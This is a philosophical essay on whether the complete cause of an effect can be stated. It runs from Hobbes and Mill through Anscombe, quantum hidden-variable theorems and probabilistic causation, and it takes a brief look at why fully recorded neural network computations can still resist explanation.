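# Can the complete cause of an effect be stated? Sufficient causes and the explanation of complex and learned systems

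## What a complete cause is

The complete cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together guarantee it. Ordinary causal statements name only a small part of this set. In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher Mackie (1965) imagined experts who investigate a house fire and conclude that an electrical short circuit caused it. The short circuit alone would not have burned the house. The fire also needed flammable material near the wire and oxygen in the air, though Mackie does not list oxygen and few fire investigators would. There also had to be no working sprinkler at the right spot, which shows that the absence of something can be one of the conditions.

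The experts know all this, and leaving it out does not make their report worse. But the omissions make it hard to say how the short circuit is related to the fire. The short circuit did not guarantee a fire, because in a bare concrete room it would not have started one. The house could also have caught fire in another way, since, as Mackie points out, somebody might have knocked over a lighted oil stove.

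A *sufficient condition* is a condition, or a set of conditions, that is enough for the effect to occur. The short circuit was sufficient for the fire only together with the flammable material, the oxygen, the missing sprinkler and whatever else the fire depended on.

A *needed condition* is a condition without which the effect would not have occurred in the circumstances. We need the phrase "in the circumstances" because other things can set houses on fire. On that evening nobody knocked over a stove, so if we hold the rest of the evening fixed and take away the short circuit, there is no fire. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a commentary on Mackie's later book, gives his version of the test, which requires that the two events are distinct, that both occurred, and that in the circumstances the one would not have occurred without the other. The short circuit passes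 this test, and so does the presence of oxygen if we count standing conditions as well as events.

A *necessitating cause* is a cause that cannot be present without its effect following. The short circuit is far from meeting this definition. If anything meets it, the full set of conditions does.

People use "necessary cause" both for conditions that are needed for an effect and for causes that necessitate it. Suppose an insurance assessor writes that the short circuit was a necessary cause of the fire. She is right if she means that the house would not have burned without it, but wrong if she means that it made the fire inevitable, because a sprinkler would have stopped the fire. Conditions can also make an effect inevitable without being needed for it. If a stove had tipped over at the same moment and set fire to the same room, the short circuit and its accompanying conditions would still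 have been enough to make a fire inevitable, but the house would have burned without them.

Present-day epidemiology has a similar pair of ideas. *Unraveling Causality*, a survey of the field's methods, separates a framework for "what if?" questions from one for "why does it happen?" questions. In the fire example, we test whether the short circuit was needed by asking what would have happened without it, and we look for a set of conditions that sufficed when we ask what brought the fire about.

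Requiring a single condition to be necessary for its effect, or sufficient for it, rules out most of what people call causes. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* collects definitions of "cause" from the epidemiological literature, along with the main criticism of each. Very few diseases have a cause without which they cannot occur, and only a few have one with which they must occur. Another definition requires several components that together lead to the effect, though none is sufficient alone. This definition avoids both criticisms, but the article calls it unnecessarily complex for simple cases, such as a plain relation between dose and response.

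### Hobbes's entire cause

The idea of a set of components that jointly guarantee the effect is much older than epidemiology. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined it in *De Corpore* ("On Body"), the opening part of his philosophical system, which came out in Latin in 1655 and in English translation in 1656. Duncan notes in *Hobbes on Powers, Accidents, and Motions* that it is unclear how closely Hobbes supervised the translation.

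Hobbes describes causation as bodies acting on bodies. The body that acts is the *agent*, and the body that changes is the *patient*. Both have *accidents*, an old word for properties such as heat or motion, and an agent produces its effect because of these properties. A fire warms a hand because it is hot. If being a body were enough, every body would warm hands.

In the third article of chapter 9, Hobbes defines a cause "simply, or An Entire Cause", as the aggregate of all the accidents of the agents, however many there are, and of the patient. When all these accidents are present, "it cannot be understood but that the Effect is produced", and if any one of them is missing, the effect can only be understood as not produced.

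The clause about presence makes the whole collection a necessitating cause, and the clause about absence makes each member of it a needed condition. Hobbes's names for both contain the word "necessary". He calls a single accident without which the effect cannot occur a *causa sine qua non*, or "Cause Necessary by Supposition". A necessary cause, without the qualifier, is one whose effect must follow once we suppose the cause present. When Hobbes writes that every effect has a necessary cause, he means the necessitating kind.

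Together, the clauses require a list that is long enough to guarantee the effect but contains nothing the effect doesn't need. The colour of the burning house's front door does not belong on the list, because the house would have burned whatever colour the door was. A complete cause therefore includes much less than a complete description of the scene. As Duncan reads Hobbes, the aggregate that makes up a complete cause is just the individual accidents, not an additional thing that depends on them.

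*The causal pie model*, an article that applies an epidemiological model to biology, borrows an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman that illustrates both clauses. A lamp depends on its bulb, the wiring, a switch in the right position, the electricity grid and a power source for the grid. The lamp shines when all five are in place and goes out if any one is missing. The article concludes that each factor is 100% responsible for the light, so the system contains 500% causality. The percentages need not add up to 100 because every factor is needed.

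*Educational note* quotes Rothman's definition of a sufficient cause, from a 1976 paper, as one that "inevitably produces the effect". This is close to Hobbes's clause about presence. Rothman's sufficient causes are usually combinations of smaller causes. For example, smoking and the use of oral contraceptives are among the conditions that together bring on a heart attack in a younger woman.

The house fire divides less neatly into agent and patient. The agent's share is the current in the damaged wire and the heat it gives off, and the patient's share is the dryness of the timber and its closeness to the wire. Hobbes calls the first the *efficient cause* and the second the *material cause*, and insists that each is only part of the entire cause. Even a violent short circuit won't start a fire beside wet brick, nor will dry timber catch fire beside a sound wire. Hobbes's point usefully corrects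 the habit of looking for causes only among the things that act.

The missing sprinkler fits Hobbes's scheme less well. Mackie allows negative conditions in the set, but an absence is not obviously a property of the wire or the timber. A follower of Hobbes might reply that the relevant property is the timber's staying dry, which a working sprinkler would have prevented. That seems a fair answer, although it replaces an easily checked condition with one that nobody recorded.

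Hobbes also holds that an effect occurs at the instant its cause becomes complete. If the effect has not yet occurred, he reasons, something it requires must still be missing. The timber, the air and the ceiling without sprinklers may have been there for thirty years, but on his view the cause of the fire was not complete until the moment of ignition.

### Is the short circuit only part of the cause?

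All of this treats the short circuit as one item on a list, and so as only part of the cause. Davidson (1967), in *Causal Relations*, thought this was a mistake and traced it to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. In Davidson's example, someone says that a match lit because it was struck. Someone else objects that the striking was only part of the cause, because the match also had to be dry, there had to be enough oxygen, and the striking had to be hard enough. Davidson answers that this match was dry, in enough oxygen, and struck hard enough, so the event that caused the flame already had those features. Only the description "it was struck" is partial. If we add to the description, we may eventually be able to deduce from it and the laws of nature that a flame would follow.

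Davidson accepts that people sometimes name only part of a cause. Brutus's stab was literally only part of what caused Caesar's death, because Caesar died with more wounds than Brutus gave him. Davidson also admits that some sentences resist his treatment, such as "The failure of the sprinkling system caused the fire". If failures do not count as events, he says, "caused" in such a sentence is better read as "causally explains".

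The difference between Davidson's and Mill's views matters less here than it might seem. If Davidson is right, the experts have named the whole cause and described it briefly, whereas on Mill's view they have named only part of it. Either way, someone who wants to show that the fire had to happen must add a great deal to "short circuit", and must add the same facts, such as the presence of timber and air and the lack of a sprinkler. But Davidson warns against confusing an incomplete description of the cause with a failure to find it, and the experts have found it.

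### Three questions

The same warning applies more widely. Three questions about complete causes often run together in argument, and a "yes" to one can look like a "yes" to all:

1. Does the effect have a complete cause?
2. Can anyone state that cause?
3. Would stating it explain the effect?

Hobbes argued in *A Letter About Liberty and Necessity* that everything that happens has a complete cause, because it would not have happened if anything needed for it had been missing. The definition of a sufficient condition specifies what would count as a complete cause, but it does not establish that anything meets the definition. In *Causality and Determination*, Anscombe (1971) quotes Hobbes's definition as an example of the view she opposes, and observes that "sufficient condition" is a term of art. Its users have defined it, as they are entitled to, so that the effect occurs whenever the sufficient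 conditions are present. But the phrase sounds like "enough", and one can ask whether there might be enough to make something happen and it still not happen.

Anscombe's medical example shows how asking whether a complete cause can be stated can lead us to overlook whether one exists. A person has a single contact with someone who has a contagious disease, then falls ill, and we say that he caught it from that contact. Yet if he had asked a doctor beforehand whether he would catch it, the doctor could only have said maybe. The usual comment is that doctors seldom know the full conditions under which people invariably get a disease. Anscombe replies that this assumes there is a full set of conditions to know. Such a set may exist, but the doctor's ignorance is no evidence that it does, and we understood the claim about the contact without deciding whether it does.

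Someone can also believe firmly that a complete cause exists and have no hope of writing it down. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* takes roughly this position. It holds that the idea that every disease has a cause has been very useful in guiding research, but that the relation between environment and health may be too complex ever to describe completely. Davidson similarly argues that we often accept a causal claim because we have reason to believe that some law covers the case, even though we don't know what the law is. The fire experts likewise could not state an exceptionless law about short circuits and timber, and their causal claim doesn't require one.

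A condition can guarantee a result without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar". Perhaps Lambert livens up every seminar he attends, or perhaps he says little but has an almost unerring knack for spotting which seminars will be good. In both cases we can conclude from his presence that the seminar was good, but only in the first was it good *because* he was there.

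Logical sufficiency also doesn't track what depends on what. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, saying that A is sufficient for B is the same as saying that B is necessary for A. By that rule the fire is a necessary condition of its own complete cause. This is acceptable as logic, but it reverses the dependence, since the fire depends on its cause. Hobbes's definition avoids this problem because it admits only properties of the things that produce the change and of the thing that undergoes it. But even a sufficient condition that gets the direction right may not explain the effect. If physics is deterministic and nothing interferes from outside, a file giving the position and motion of every particle in the house just before ignition would describe a state that guarantees the fire. A homeowner who read the whole file might still never learn that the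 wiring was bad.

### Neural networks

That file is unrealistic for a house, but something very like it is routine for some computer programs. A *neural network* is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be a photograph or a sentence, coded as numbers. It passes through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by stored factors, called *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a new number by a fixed rule. The last layer gives the output, such as a label for the photograph or a score for each word that might come next in the sentence. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights or more. Engineers design the layers, but *training* sets the weights. An algorithm runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in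 the direction that reduces the error. The result is a *learned system*, one whose inner workings come from training rather than a designer's plan.

For such a network, the three questions can have different answers. The weights, the input, the rules of the computation and any random numbers it draws together determine the output, and engineers can in principle record all of them. Yet someone with the whole record of billions of multiplications may still be unable to say why the network gave that answer and not another.

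## Whether every effect has a cause that necessitates it

Engineers can list everything that fixes a neural network's output because they built the machine that computes it. Nobody designed the way a pair of dice falls, so the claim that the fall also has a complete cause needs an argument. Hobbes gave one in a dispute about free will with John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop. They discussed human freedom in the spring of 1645 at the Paris lodgings of the Marquess of Newcastle. The troubles in England had driven all three into exile, as García-Salmones Rovira (2023) relates in *Hobbes's Doctrine of Necessity*. Both debaters wrote down their views for private reading. But according to Gonville & Caius College's *Philosophy in exile*, a French friend who knew no English gave his copy of Hobbes's letter to a translator, who published it in a pirate edition in 1654. Jackson (2009), in *The public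 quarrel*, dates Bramhall's printed reply to 1655 and Hobbes's answer to 1656.

### The argument and the dice

Hobbes states the argument in a few lines of the letter. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Whatever happens had a sufficient cause, meaning a cause that lacked nothing needed to produce it. Otherwise it would not have happened.
2. A sufficient cause cannot fail to produce its effect. If it could fail, something needed would be missing, and the cause would not be sufficient.
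3. A cause that cannot fail to produce its effect necessitates it.
4. So everything that happens had a cause that necessitated it, and voluntary actions are no exception.

Hobbes wanted as chancy an example as possible, so he chose the throw of "ames-ace", a double one, which fair dice show once in thirty-six throws on average. He finds its cause partly in the dice and partly in things outside them, such as the posture of the hand, the force of the throw and the position of the table. Suppose the dice have just come up double one. Nothing needed for that result was missing, or some other result would have come up. If exactly the same dice, hand, force and table could have given a double two, Hobbes reasons, the conditions would have lacked something that the double one required. Since they lacked nothing, they could only have given the double one, and the result was necessary before the throw.

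On this view, the one-in-thirty-six probability measures what the gambler doesn't know. García-Salmones Rovira describes Hobbes as treating contingency as ignorance of necessary causes. On Hobbes's account, when a walker is caught in a shower, one necessary cause sent her out and another brought the rain, though she may attribute the event to chance.

Hobbes's example of dice makes his conclusion look better supported than it is. Most people already believe, from what they know about solid objects, that dice obey the laws of mechanics and that a slightly different flick of the wrist would explain a different result. Hobbes's argument does not use this knowledge or depend on any particular property of dice. If it is valid, it applies equally to a choice of career and to the decay of an atom.

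Hobbes was concerned with choices. His opponents defined a free agent as one that can still hold back when everything needed for the action is present. Smrcz (2017), in *The Spectre of Stoicism*, finds this view in the Jesuit philosopher Francisco Suárez, whom Bramhall followed. For Suárez, a necessary agent such as fire must act once all the prerequisites are in place, and even God could stop it only by removing one. A free agent can still do otherwise. Hobbes called the definition nonsense because if everything needed is present, the cause is sufficient, and a sufficient cause cannot fail to produce its effect.

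### Having enough and using it

In 1676 a London bookseller reissued the letter with critical observations by "a Learned Prelate of the Church of England lately deceased". The title page of the 1677 edition of *A letter about liberty and necessity written to the Duke of Newcastle* names him as Benjamin Laney, Bishop of Ely. The Oxford catalogue record for the 1676 edition also names Laney and dates his death to 1675, which fits "lately deceased".

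Laney points out that "sufficient" has two meanings. A man can have sufficient money to pay all his debts and not pay a penny. Another man with a good site, materials, workmen and funds can say he has everything he needs to build a house before he has decided whether to build. In this everyday sense, a sufficient cause can produce the effect if somebody uses it. In the stronger sense, somebody also uses it until the work is done. Laney grants that in the stronger sense the effect follows necessarily, and he expects everyone else to agree.

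Bramhall had already made a similar point from theology. In *Castigations of Mr. Hobbes his last animadversions*, a later work in his dispute with Hobbes, he wrote that God was sufficient to raise up children to Abraham out of stones but never did so.

Both bishops describe ordinary usage correctly, but Hobbes can reply that he means "sufficient" in a stronger sense, in which everything required is present and at work, including the will. The builder's decision is one of the things the house needs, so while he hesitates, his site and money are not a sufficient cause. Laney does not dispute that a sufficient cause in this sense cannot fail.

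Laney's remark about joint causes answers a different passage of the letter, where Hobbes argues that nothing begins from itself, so something else must cause the will, and voluntary actions are therefore necessitated. Laney replies that many effects need several causes together, none of which necessitates the effect by itself. The house fire, for example, needed oxygen, but oxygen alone would not have caused it. This is no objection to Hobbes's account of the entire cause, because Hobbes says only that all the causes together necessitate the effect. But Laney has noticed a real slip, since "it is necessary that every effect has a cause" does not mean the same as "every effect has a cause that makes it necessary", and a person can accept the first statement and deny the second.

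Bramhall also complained that the argument only repeats itself. Hobbes had restated it to say that whatever is an agent works, that whatever works lacks nothing required for its action, and that it is therefore a sufficient cause and so a necessary one. Bramhall called this *idem per idem*, "the same by the same". Saying that an agent lacked nothing it needed to produce its effect is just another way of saying that it produced the effect.

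### What the definition leaves unproved

Bramhall's complaint becomes more precise if we separate two claims that Hobbes conflates. The first is that every condition the effect requires is present. The second is that, given those conditions, the effect cannot fail to occur.

Suppose a coin is random in the strictest sense, so that no earlier fact settles how it lands. Someone tosses it and it lands heads. Everything needed for heads was present, including a coin with a head on it, a toss, and a floor to land on. Then they toss it again under exactly the same conditions and it lands tails. Hobbes has to say that something needed for heads was missing on the second toss, but by assumption nothing differed before the coin landed. He can point only to the absence of heads, which is the result he was supposed to explain.

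Such coins may not exist. The example shows only that an effect is not made certain just because every condition it needs is present. To conclude that it is certain, Hobbes also needs the principle that whenever an effect fails to occur, some condition it needed was absent. That principle is roughly determinism, which is what he set out to prove.

Hobbes can define "sufficient" either way, but he still needs the principle. If a sufficient cause is one that lacks nothing needed, we can easily agree that whatever happens has one, because it would not have happened if a needed condition were missing. But he must still prove that such a cause cannot fail. If a sufficient cause is instead one that makes its effect certain, then it cannot fail, by definition, and he must prove that everything has such a cause. His reason, "else it had not been", no longer helps, because we can infer from an event's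 happening that nothing prevented it, but not that something guaranteed it.

### Necessity upon supposition

Bramhall granted Hobbes, "out of grace and curtesie", that every effect in the world has sufficient causes, and that every effect is necessary once we suppose that the free and contingent causes have taken the course they took. He called this necessity "upon supposition" and denied that it was the *antecedent* necessity Hobbes needed, which holds before those causes have settled anything. When Hobbes treated the concession as a surrender, Bramhall protested that Hobbes had taken more than he was given.

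Two statements are easy to confuse here. Write C for the complete cause, E for the effect and □ for "it is necessary that". The definition of a complete cause gives us

□(if C, then E).

To conclude that the effect was necessary (□E), we also need the premise that the cause was necessary (□C). Philosophers of the time called the necessity of the conditional, □(C → E), the *necessity of the consequence*, and the necessity of the effect, □E, the *necessity of the consequent*. Laney's example was that Hobbes must shoe his goose if he doesn't want it to go barefoot, but shoeing a goose is not necessary in itself.

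Laney used the same distinction against another of Hobbes's proofs. Hobbes had argued that it is necessary that tomorrow it will rain or not rain, so if it isn't necessary that it will rain, it must be necessary that it won't. Laney replied that if he were confined to the City of London, he would have to live either in Cheapside or in some other part of the City, but he would not be obliged to live in Cheapside. In symbols, □(R or not R) does not entail that □R or □(not R). This reply seems decisive to me, and it leaves Hobbes with only the argument from sufficient causes.

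Bramhall's distinction makes the double one necessary when the dice are thrown but leaves open whether it was necessary before. In an earlier reply, he had gone through Hobbes's list of causes, asking what made it necessary for the thrower to hold his hand that way, use just that much force, or throw onto that table. Hobbes answered that Bramhall was inferring from our ignorance of the causes that there were none. This is a fair criticism of Bramhall's inference, but our ignorance doesn't show that there were such causes, either. Hobbes added that God foreknows them all, but his argument from the word "sufficient" did not use that premise.

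One of Bramhall's examples resembles our house fire. A man lights a fire to warm himself, and another man steals part of it and burns down a house. The burning brand may be necessarily connected to the blaze, but it doesn't follow that the house was already bound to burn when the first man lit his fire. That would follow only if the theft also had a complete cause, already under way at that time. Hobbes accepts this, so he has to find a complete cause for each condition, then for each condition of that condition, and so on back.

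Smrcz argues that the many kinds of necessity in the dispute all depend on one issue, whether the prerequisites of an event are themselves necessary, and that Bramhall was right to read Hobbes as answering yes. That seems right, and it also shows how narrow the disagreement was. Laney concedes that fire heats necessarily, that the motions of hand, die and table together necessarily produce a certain cast, and that even a person acts necessarily once he has irrevocably made up his mind. He defends liberty only for the period between the start of deliberation and the final resolve, and says Hobbes will find no opponent on the rest. The more serious doubts about Hobbes's conclusion have since come from the behaviour of matter, where Laney had conceded necessity.

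### Beginnings without causes

Hobbes had a separate argument that whatever begins must have a cause. He says that if we imagine something beginning without one, we find as much reason for it to begin at one time as at another. We would then have equal reason to think that it begins at all times, which is impossible. He concludes that some special cause must have made it begin when it did.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked this reasoning in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Pomona College's *Hobbes on liberty and necessity*, a set of class notes, quotes the passage and identifies Hobbes as one of the unnamed philosophers Hume had in mind. Hume's first point is that the idea of a cause is distinct from the idea of its effect, so we can conceive of an object as absent at one moment and present at the next without also conceiving of anything that produced it. This involves no contradiction,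 so reasoning from ideas alone cannot rule it out.

Hume's other point is about Hobbes's argument from times. Hobbes finds it absurd that a thing should begin at one moment rather than another if nothing fixes the moment. Hume asks why this is any harder to accept than the thing's existing when nothing fixes whether it exists. Someone who doubts that things need causes to exist will also doubt that they need causes to exist at a particular time, so Hobbes has used one form of the disputed principle to support another.

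One can resist Hume's first point, because people can seem to conceive of impossible things, such as a largest prime number. So conceiving of an uncaused beginning does not show that one could occur. But Hume's point works as a reply to Hobbes, who had rested his case on what a person can imagine. If we can imagine a beginning without a cause, Hobbes's argument fails, even if every beginning does have a cause.

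Hume rejected the claim to have demonstrated that every event has a cause, but he did not conclude that things happen without causes. As Pomona College notes, he agreed with Hobbes that human actions are as subject to causal necessity as anything else. Without a demonstration, anyone who holds that every event has a cause must argue from experience, citing how often people have looked for causes and found them. That is decent evidence for causes of some kind, but weaker evidence for causes that guarantee their effects, since the causes people usually find, such as the short circuit, guarantee very little.

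### Causing without guaranteeing

Hume's objection concerns events with no cause, but Anscombe's applies even if every event has one. In *Causality and Determination*, her inaugural lecture at Cambridge, Anscombe observes that philosophers have associated causality with necessity throughout the history of the subject, and asks why. She proposes that necessity is not part of the meaning of "cause". On her view, a cause is what an effect comes from, a relation she calls *derivativeness*. *Causality and derivativeness*, a paper on the lecture, describes this relation, which Anscombe offers in place of a semi-technical analysis, as the obvious but little considered core of causality.

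Her case of the patient who caught a disease from a single contact illustrates this. Suppose instead that he met two infected people on the same day, each carrying a different strain. A laboratory can identify the strain in his blood and so establish which of the two infected him. The technicians can do this without learning whether the meeting made his illness inevitable.

A defender of Hobbes might object that "comes from" just means "causes", and that we need a law to tell when one thing really comes from another. The first point is fair, since Anscombe does not claim to define causation in non-causal terms. The second is less convincing. Laws may well help us find out what came from what, but the laws we use for this are often only generalizations that an exposure *can* lead to illness, or does so in some proportion of cases.

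If Anscombe is right, Hobbes needs one more premise than he thought, because someone can grant that everything has a cause and still ask whether the cause necessitates its effect. She concludes that we should not settle the question of determinism before investigating it. In her view, philosophers often do, and go on thinking as determinists despite quantum physics.

### What quantum measurement adds

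Quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms, electrons and light, predicts only the probability of each result for most measurements. If a technician puts a weak radioactive sample beside a Geiger counter and the counter clicks within a minute, the sample caused the click. But the theory gives only a probability of a click within that minute, however carefully she describes the sample.

Glynn (2011), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, writes that the world's basic workings seem to be probabilistic, at least on the standard "collapse" interpretations of quantum mechanics. On these interpretations, a system sometimes jumps at random into one of several possible states. He adds that this has done little to persuade people, including philosophers, that the world contains no causes, which gives some support to Anscombe.

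A follower of Hobbes will say that quantum mechanics is incomplete and that its probabilities stand for facts we haven't discovered, as they do with dice. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen suspected something like this. Suppose that a measurement gives "plus" or "minus" with probability ½ each, and that every particle carries a hidden mark Z, which is 0 or 1 equally often. Plus has probability ¾ when Z is 0 and ¼ when Z is 1. Someone who can't see Z will still find the usual frequencies, because ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½, but someone who can see it will predict better. Colbeck and Renner use a hidden parameter of this kind as a toy example in *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes* (2012), although the numbers here are only for illustration. Hobbes's complete cause would be a Z that made the probability of plus either one or zero.

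In *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (2011), the physicists Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner argued that if experimenters can choose their measurements freely, no extension of quantum theory can give more information about future outcomes than the theory already gives. Their theorem applies whether or not the extension is deterministic or takes the form of hidden variables like Z.

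A simple case shows the core of the reasoning. Physicists can prepare two particles so that detectors far apart, one for each particle, always give the same result when they point in the same direction, while each detector by itself shows plus and minus equally often. Such particles are *entangled*. Physicists can then choose a series of directions, assigned alternately to the left and right detectors, in which each direction is turned by a small angle from the one before and the last is almost opposite to the first. Quantum theory predicts that neighbouring directions will almost always give matching results, and that the first and last will almost always give opposite ones.

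Suppose that, given some extra fact Z, the left detector has probability *p* of showing plus in the first direction. The right detector, in the next direction, must have nearly the same probability of showing plus, or the two results would differ too often. The same reasoning applies to each later direction, so the right detector's probability in the last direction is also near *p*. But its result there is almost always the opposite of the left detector's result in the first direction, so its probability must also be near 1 − *p*, which means *p* is close to one half.

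With *N* directions for each detector, the average distance of *p* from one half is at most *N* sin²(π/4*N*). This bound is about 0.06 for ten directions and 0.006 for a hundred, and it shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. So Z makes no difference to the prediction. If the assumptions hold, these results have no complete cause in Hobbes's sense.

The reasoning depends on the left detector's *p* being the same whichever way the right detector points. Colbeck and Renner derive this from free choice. Under their strict definition, a choice of measurement is free if it is independent of every event outside its *future light cone*, which contains the events that a signal from the choice could reach without travelling faster than light. The other detector's result lies outside this cone because it occurs at the same moment and far away.

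Read literally, this definition rules out Hobbes's view of human choice, because he held that earlier causes fix every choice. But the proof requires only that the detector settings be independent of Z and of what happens at the other detector. An experimenter could set her detector by throwing dice, even if the result had a complete cause, as long as that cause had nothing to do with the particles.

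### The Bohmian reply

*Bohmian mechanics*, however, is a deterministic theory that reproduces the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics. In it, particles have definite positions at all times, and a wave guides their motion. The initial positions, the wave and the experimental arrangement together fix every result. The theory's predictions are probabilistic because nobody can know the positions more precisely than the quantum probabilities allow.

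The theorem does not apply to Bohmian mechanics because, once we take the exact positions into account, the result at one detector can depend on how someone has set another, however distant. Under Colbeck and Renner's definition, the distant choice is then not free. Ghirardi and Romano (2013), in *About possible extensions of quantum theory*, reject this use of the word. They argue that if the theorem were correct as stated, Bohmian mechanics would be incompatible with free will, and that this result comes from equating free will with the impossibility of signalling, without justification.

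I think they are right about the word. If an experimenter's choice affects something far away, she may still have made it freely. The theorem is still useful after the assumption is renamed, because it excludes a large class of theories in which extra facts improve prediction and distant settings make no difference. *Epistemic Boundaries and Quantum Uncertainty* (2023) cites a related 2016 paper by Gijs Leegwater, "An impossibility theorem for parameter independent hidden variable theories", whose title states the restriction. "Parameter independent" means that, given the hidden facts, the local result does not depend on the distant setting.

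The proof is also still in dispute. In the preprint *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, Lin (2025) finds an error in an earlier criticism of the theorem, but also an unwarranted assumption in the proof itself. On Lin's account, we can be sure that no theory predicts better than quantum mechanics only when quantum mechanics makes the result completely certain or completely uncertain. The fifty-fifty case above is completely uncertain, so the theorem's conclusion would still hold there. A better theory might be possible for a measurement with probabilities of, say, 0.8 and 0.2, and Lin studies how much better it could be for pairs of entangled particles.

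So physics has not refuted Hobbes's conclusion, but holding it now requires further assumptions. In Bohmian mechanics every measurement result has a complete cause, but the conditions that make up that cause must include the setting of an instrument that may be many miles away. Even then, nobody could state the cause of a particular result in advance, because nobody could know the particles' exact positions. Under a collapse interpretation, some effects have no complete cause. The choice between the two depends on what one wants from a physical theory, not on the definition of "sufficient".

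### A complete cause of the probability

There is a fallback for those who accept chance but want to keep something of Hobbes. Perhaps the conditions don't guarantee the effect, but they do guarantee its probability. Call a set of conditions C a complete cause of the probability of E if adding any further fact F from before the effect would leave that probability unchanged:

P(E, given C and F) = P(E, given C).

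A set of conditions is complete if adding further conditions would not change the probability of the effect. Hobbes's complete cause is the special case in which that probability is one. In these terms, Colbeck and Renner claim that the quantum description of a particle and its measurement is already complete.

It is important that the set includes every relevant fact. In *Probabilities and Causes*, Papineau (1985) supposes that 90% of infected patients who take penicillin recover, but only 10% of those over seventy do. A patient over seventy takes it and recovers. If we could explain her recovery by the overall 90% recovery rate, we could have explained her death just as well by the 90% failure rate among the old. To avoid explaining whichever result occurs, we have to use the probability that takes all the relevant facts into account. If age is the only other factor that matters, her probability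 of recovery was 10%.

On the view Papineau calls standard, which he traces to the philosopher Carl Hempel, a complete cause of an outcome's probability also explains the outcome if the probability is high, and explains it better the higher the probability is. Papineau disagrees. He considers a casino with a truly random roulette wheel, where the zero gives the house an advantage. With one zero on the wheel and ten thousand separate, equal bets on red, the chance that the house finishes ahead is over 99%. Papineau thinks the zero causes only this high chance, though it seems natural to say that it causes the house to win on most evenings. The house might have lost on another night with the same chance, so he sees no reason to suppose we can explain why it won, rather than only why it was very likely to win.

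Papineau's position makes it easier to interpret statistics. If smoking raises the probability of cancer from 1% to 10%, and no third factor accounts for the difference, researchers conclude that smoking causes cancer without having to show that it makes cancer probable. Papineau can say that smoking is part of what fixes the chance of cancer, which is all the figures support if the outcome is a matter of chance. He finds it hard to believe that a 10% chance could explain why a particular smoker got cancer, when that smoker had a 90% chance of avoiding it.

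I find this persuasive about explanation but less so about causation. On Papineau's view, the radioactive sample caused a probability of a click but not the click itself, which seems wrong. The click came from the sample, just as the patient's illness came from his contact. Many philosophers have tried to preserve the idea that single chancy events have causes by saying that a cause raises the probability of its effect. Glynn shows that the simple version of this idea fails, because a cause doesn't always raise the probability of its effect, and something that raises an event's probability doesn't always cause it. For example, a falling barometer makes a storm more probable without causing it.

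In another of Glynn's examples, a doctor is equally likely to give a patient a high dose of a drug, a low dose or none. The patient's chance of recovery is 0.9 with the high dose, 0.4 with the low dose and 0.1 with none. The doctor gives the low dose and the patient recovers. Without the low dose, the chance of recovery would have been 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. So the low dose lowered the probability of recovery from 0.5 to 0.4, yet it plausibly caused the recovery.

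We can make sense of the example by asking what we are comparing the low dose with. It helped compared with no dose, but not compared with a high dose. Asking the same question clears up much of the disagreement about explanation. Suppose two patients receive the low dose, and each has a true 0.4 chance of recovery that no further fact about either of them would change. One recovers and the other dies. We can explain why the first had a better chance than she would have had without treatment, and we can trace the drug through her body to the infection it cleared. But the complete cause of the probability does not explain why she recovered and the other patient did not, because it was the same for both.

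## How many conditions a complete cause contains

To state a complete cause, whether of an effect or only of its probability, we have to know when the list of conditions is finished. The list can grow outward, as we notice more conditions around the effect that had to hold, and backward, as we ask what caused each of them.

### Mill's sum of conditions

Mill, in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, imagines a man who eats a particular dish and dies of it. People say that the dish killed him, and they are right that he would have lived if he had not eaten it. But another diner might eat the same dish and be fine. Mill thinks death invariably follows the combination of eating the dish, a certain bodily constitution, a certain state of health at the time, and perhaps even a certain state of the atmosphere, and that the real cause is this whole combination. We single out the meal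 because it came last, but the death depended just as much on the other conditions.

Mill also drops Hobbes's division between agent and patient. A falling stone and the earth attract each other, and a poison kills only through the victim's organs. The victim's properties therefore count as conditions of the death equally with the poison's.

The list includes absences too. In Mill's example, the enemy surprises an army because a sentinel has left his post. The sentinel's absence only removed something that would have prevented the surprise. It did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep. Still, Mill defines the cause as the sum of all the conditions, "positive and negative taken together".

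Absences make the list of conditions open-ended. In the house fire, the positive conditions were things in or near the house, so an investigator could list them. The negative conditions include the absence of a sprinkler, of a burst pipe above the wire, of a guest with a fire extinguisher, and of a flood. Anything that could have stopped the fire, wherever it might have come from, adds an absence to the list, and it is always possible to think of another.

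Mill puts all of these under one heading, the absence of counteracting causes. This makes the list much shorter, but it could also make the list trivially sufficient. If a counteracting cause is simply whatever would have stopped the fire, then a short circuit, dry timber, air and "nothing to stop a fire" guarantee a fire by definition, and Bramhall could again complain of *idem per idem*.

Mill answers that causes that counteract others mostly do so by the same laws by which they produce their ordinary effects. Gravity slows a rising ball by the same pull that makes a dropped ball fall, and an alkali removes an acid's sourness by combining with it. Someone who knows these laws can recognise a counteracting cause without waiting to see whether the effect occurs. But to be sure that none is present, she would have to know every law by which anything could interfere.

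### Russell's penny

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the difficulty was more fundamental and that philosophers should stop using the word "cause". *On the Notion of Cause* (Russell, 1913) gives the example of a man who drops a penny into a machine to get a ticket.

Russell begins with the form a causal law would have to take: whenever an event of one kind occurs, an event of another kind follows after a certain interval. Such a law is informative only if the first event can happen again, so we must not describe that event too exactly. If the description included the penny's precise temperature, the event would happen at most once.

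He then argues that some time must pass between the cause and the effect. No instant comes directly after another, since there are always more instants in between. Having the cause last for a while and stop where the effect starts does not help, because only the last part of the cause would touch the effect, and we could keep cutting off earlier parts without ever reaching a necessary one.

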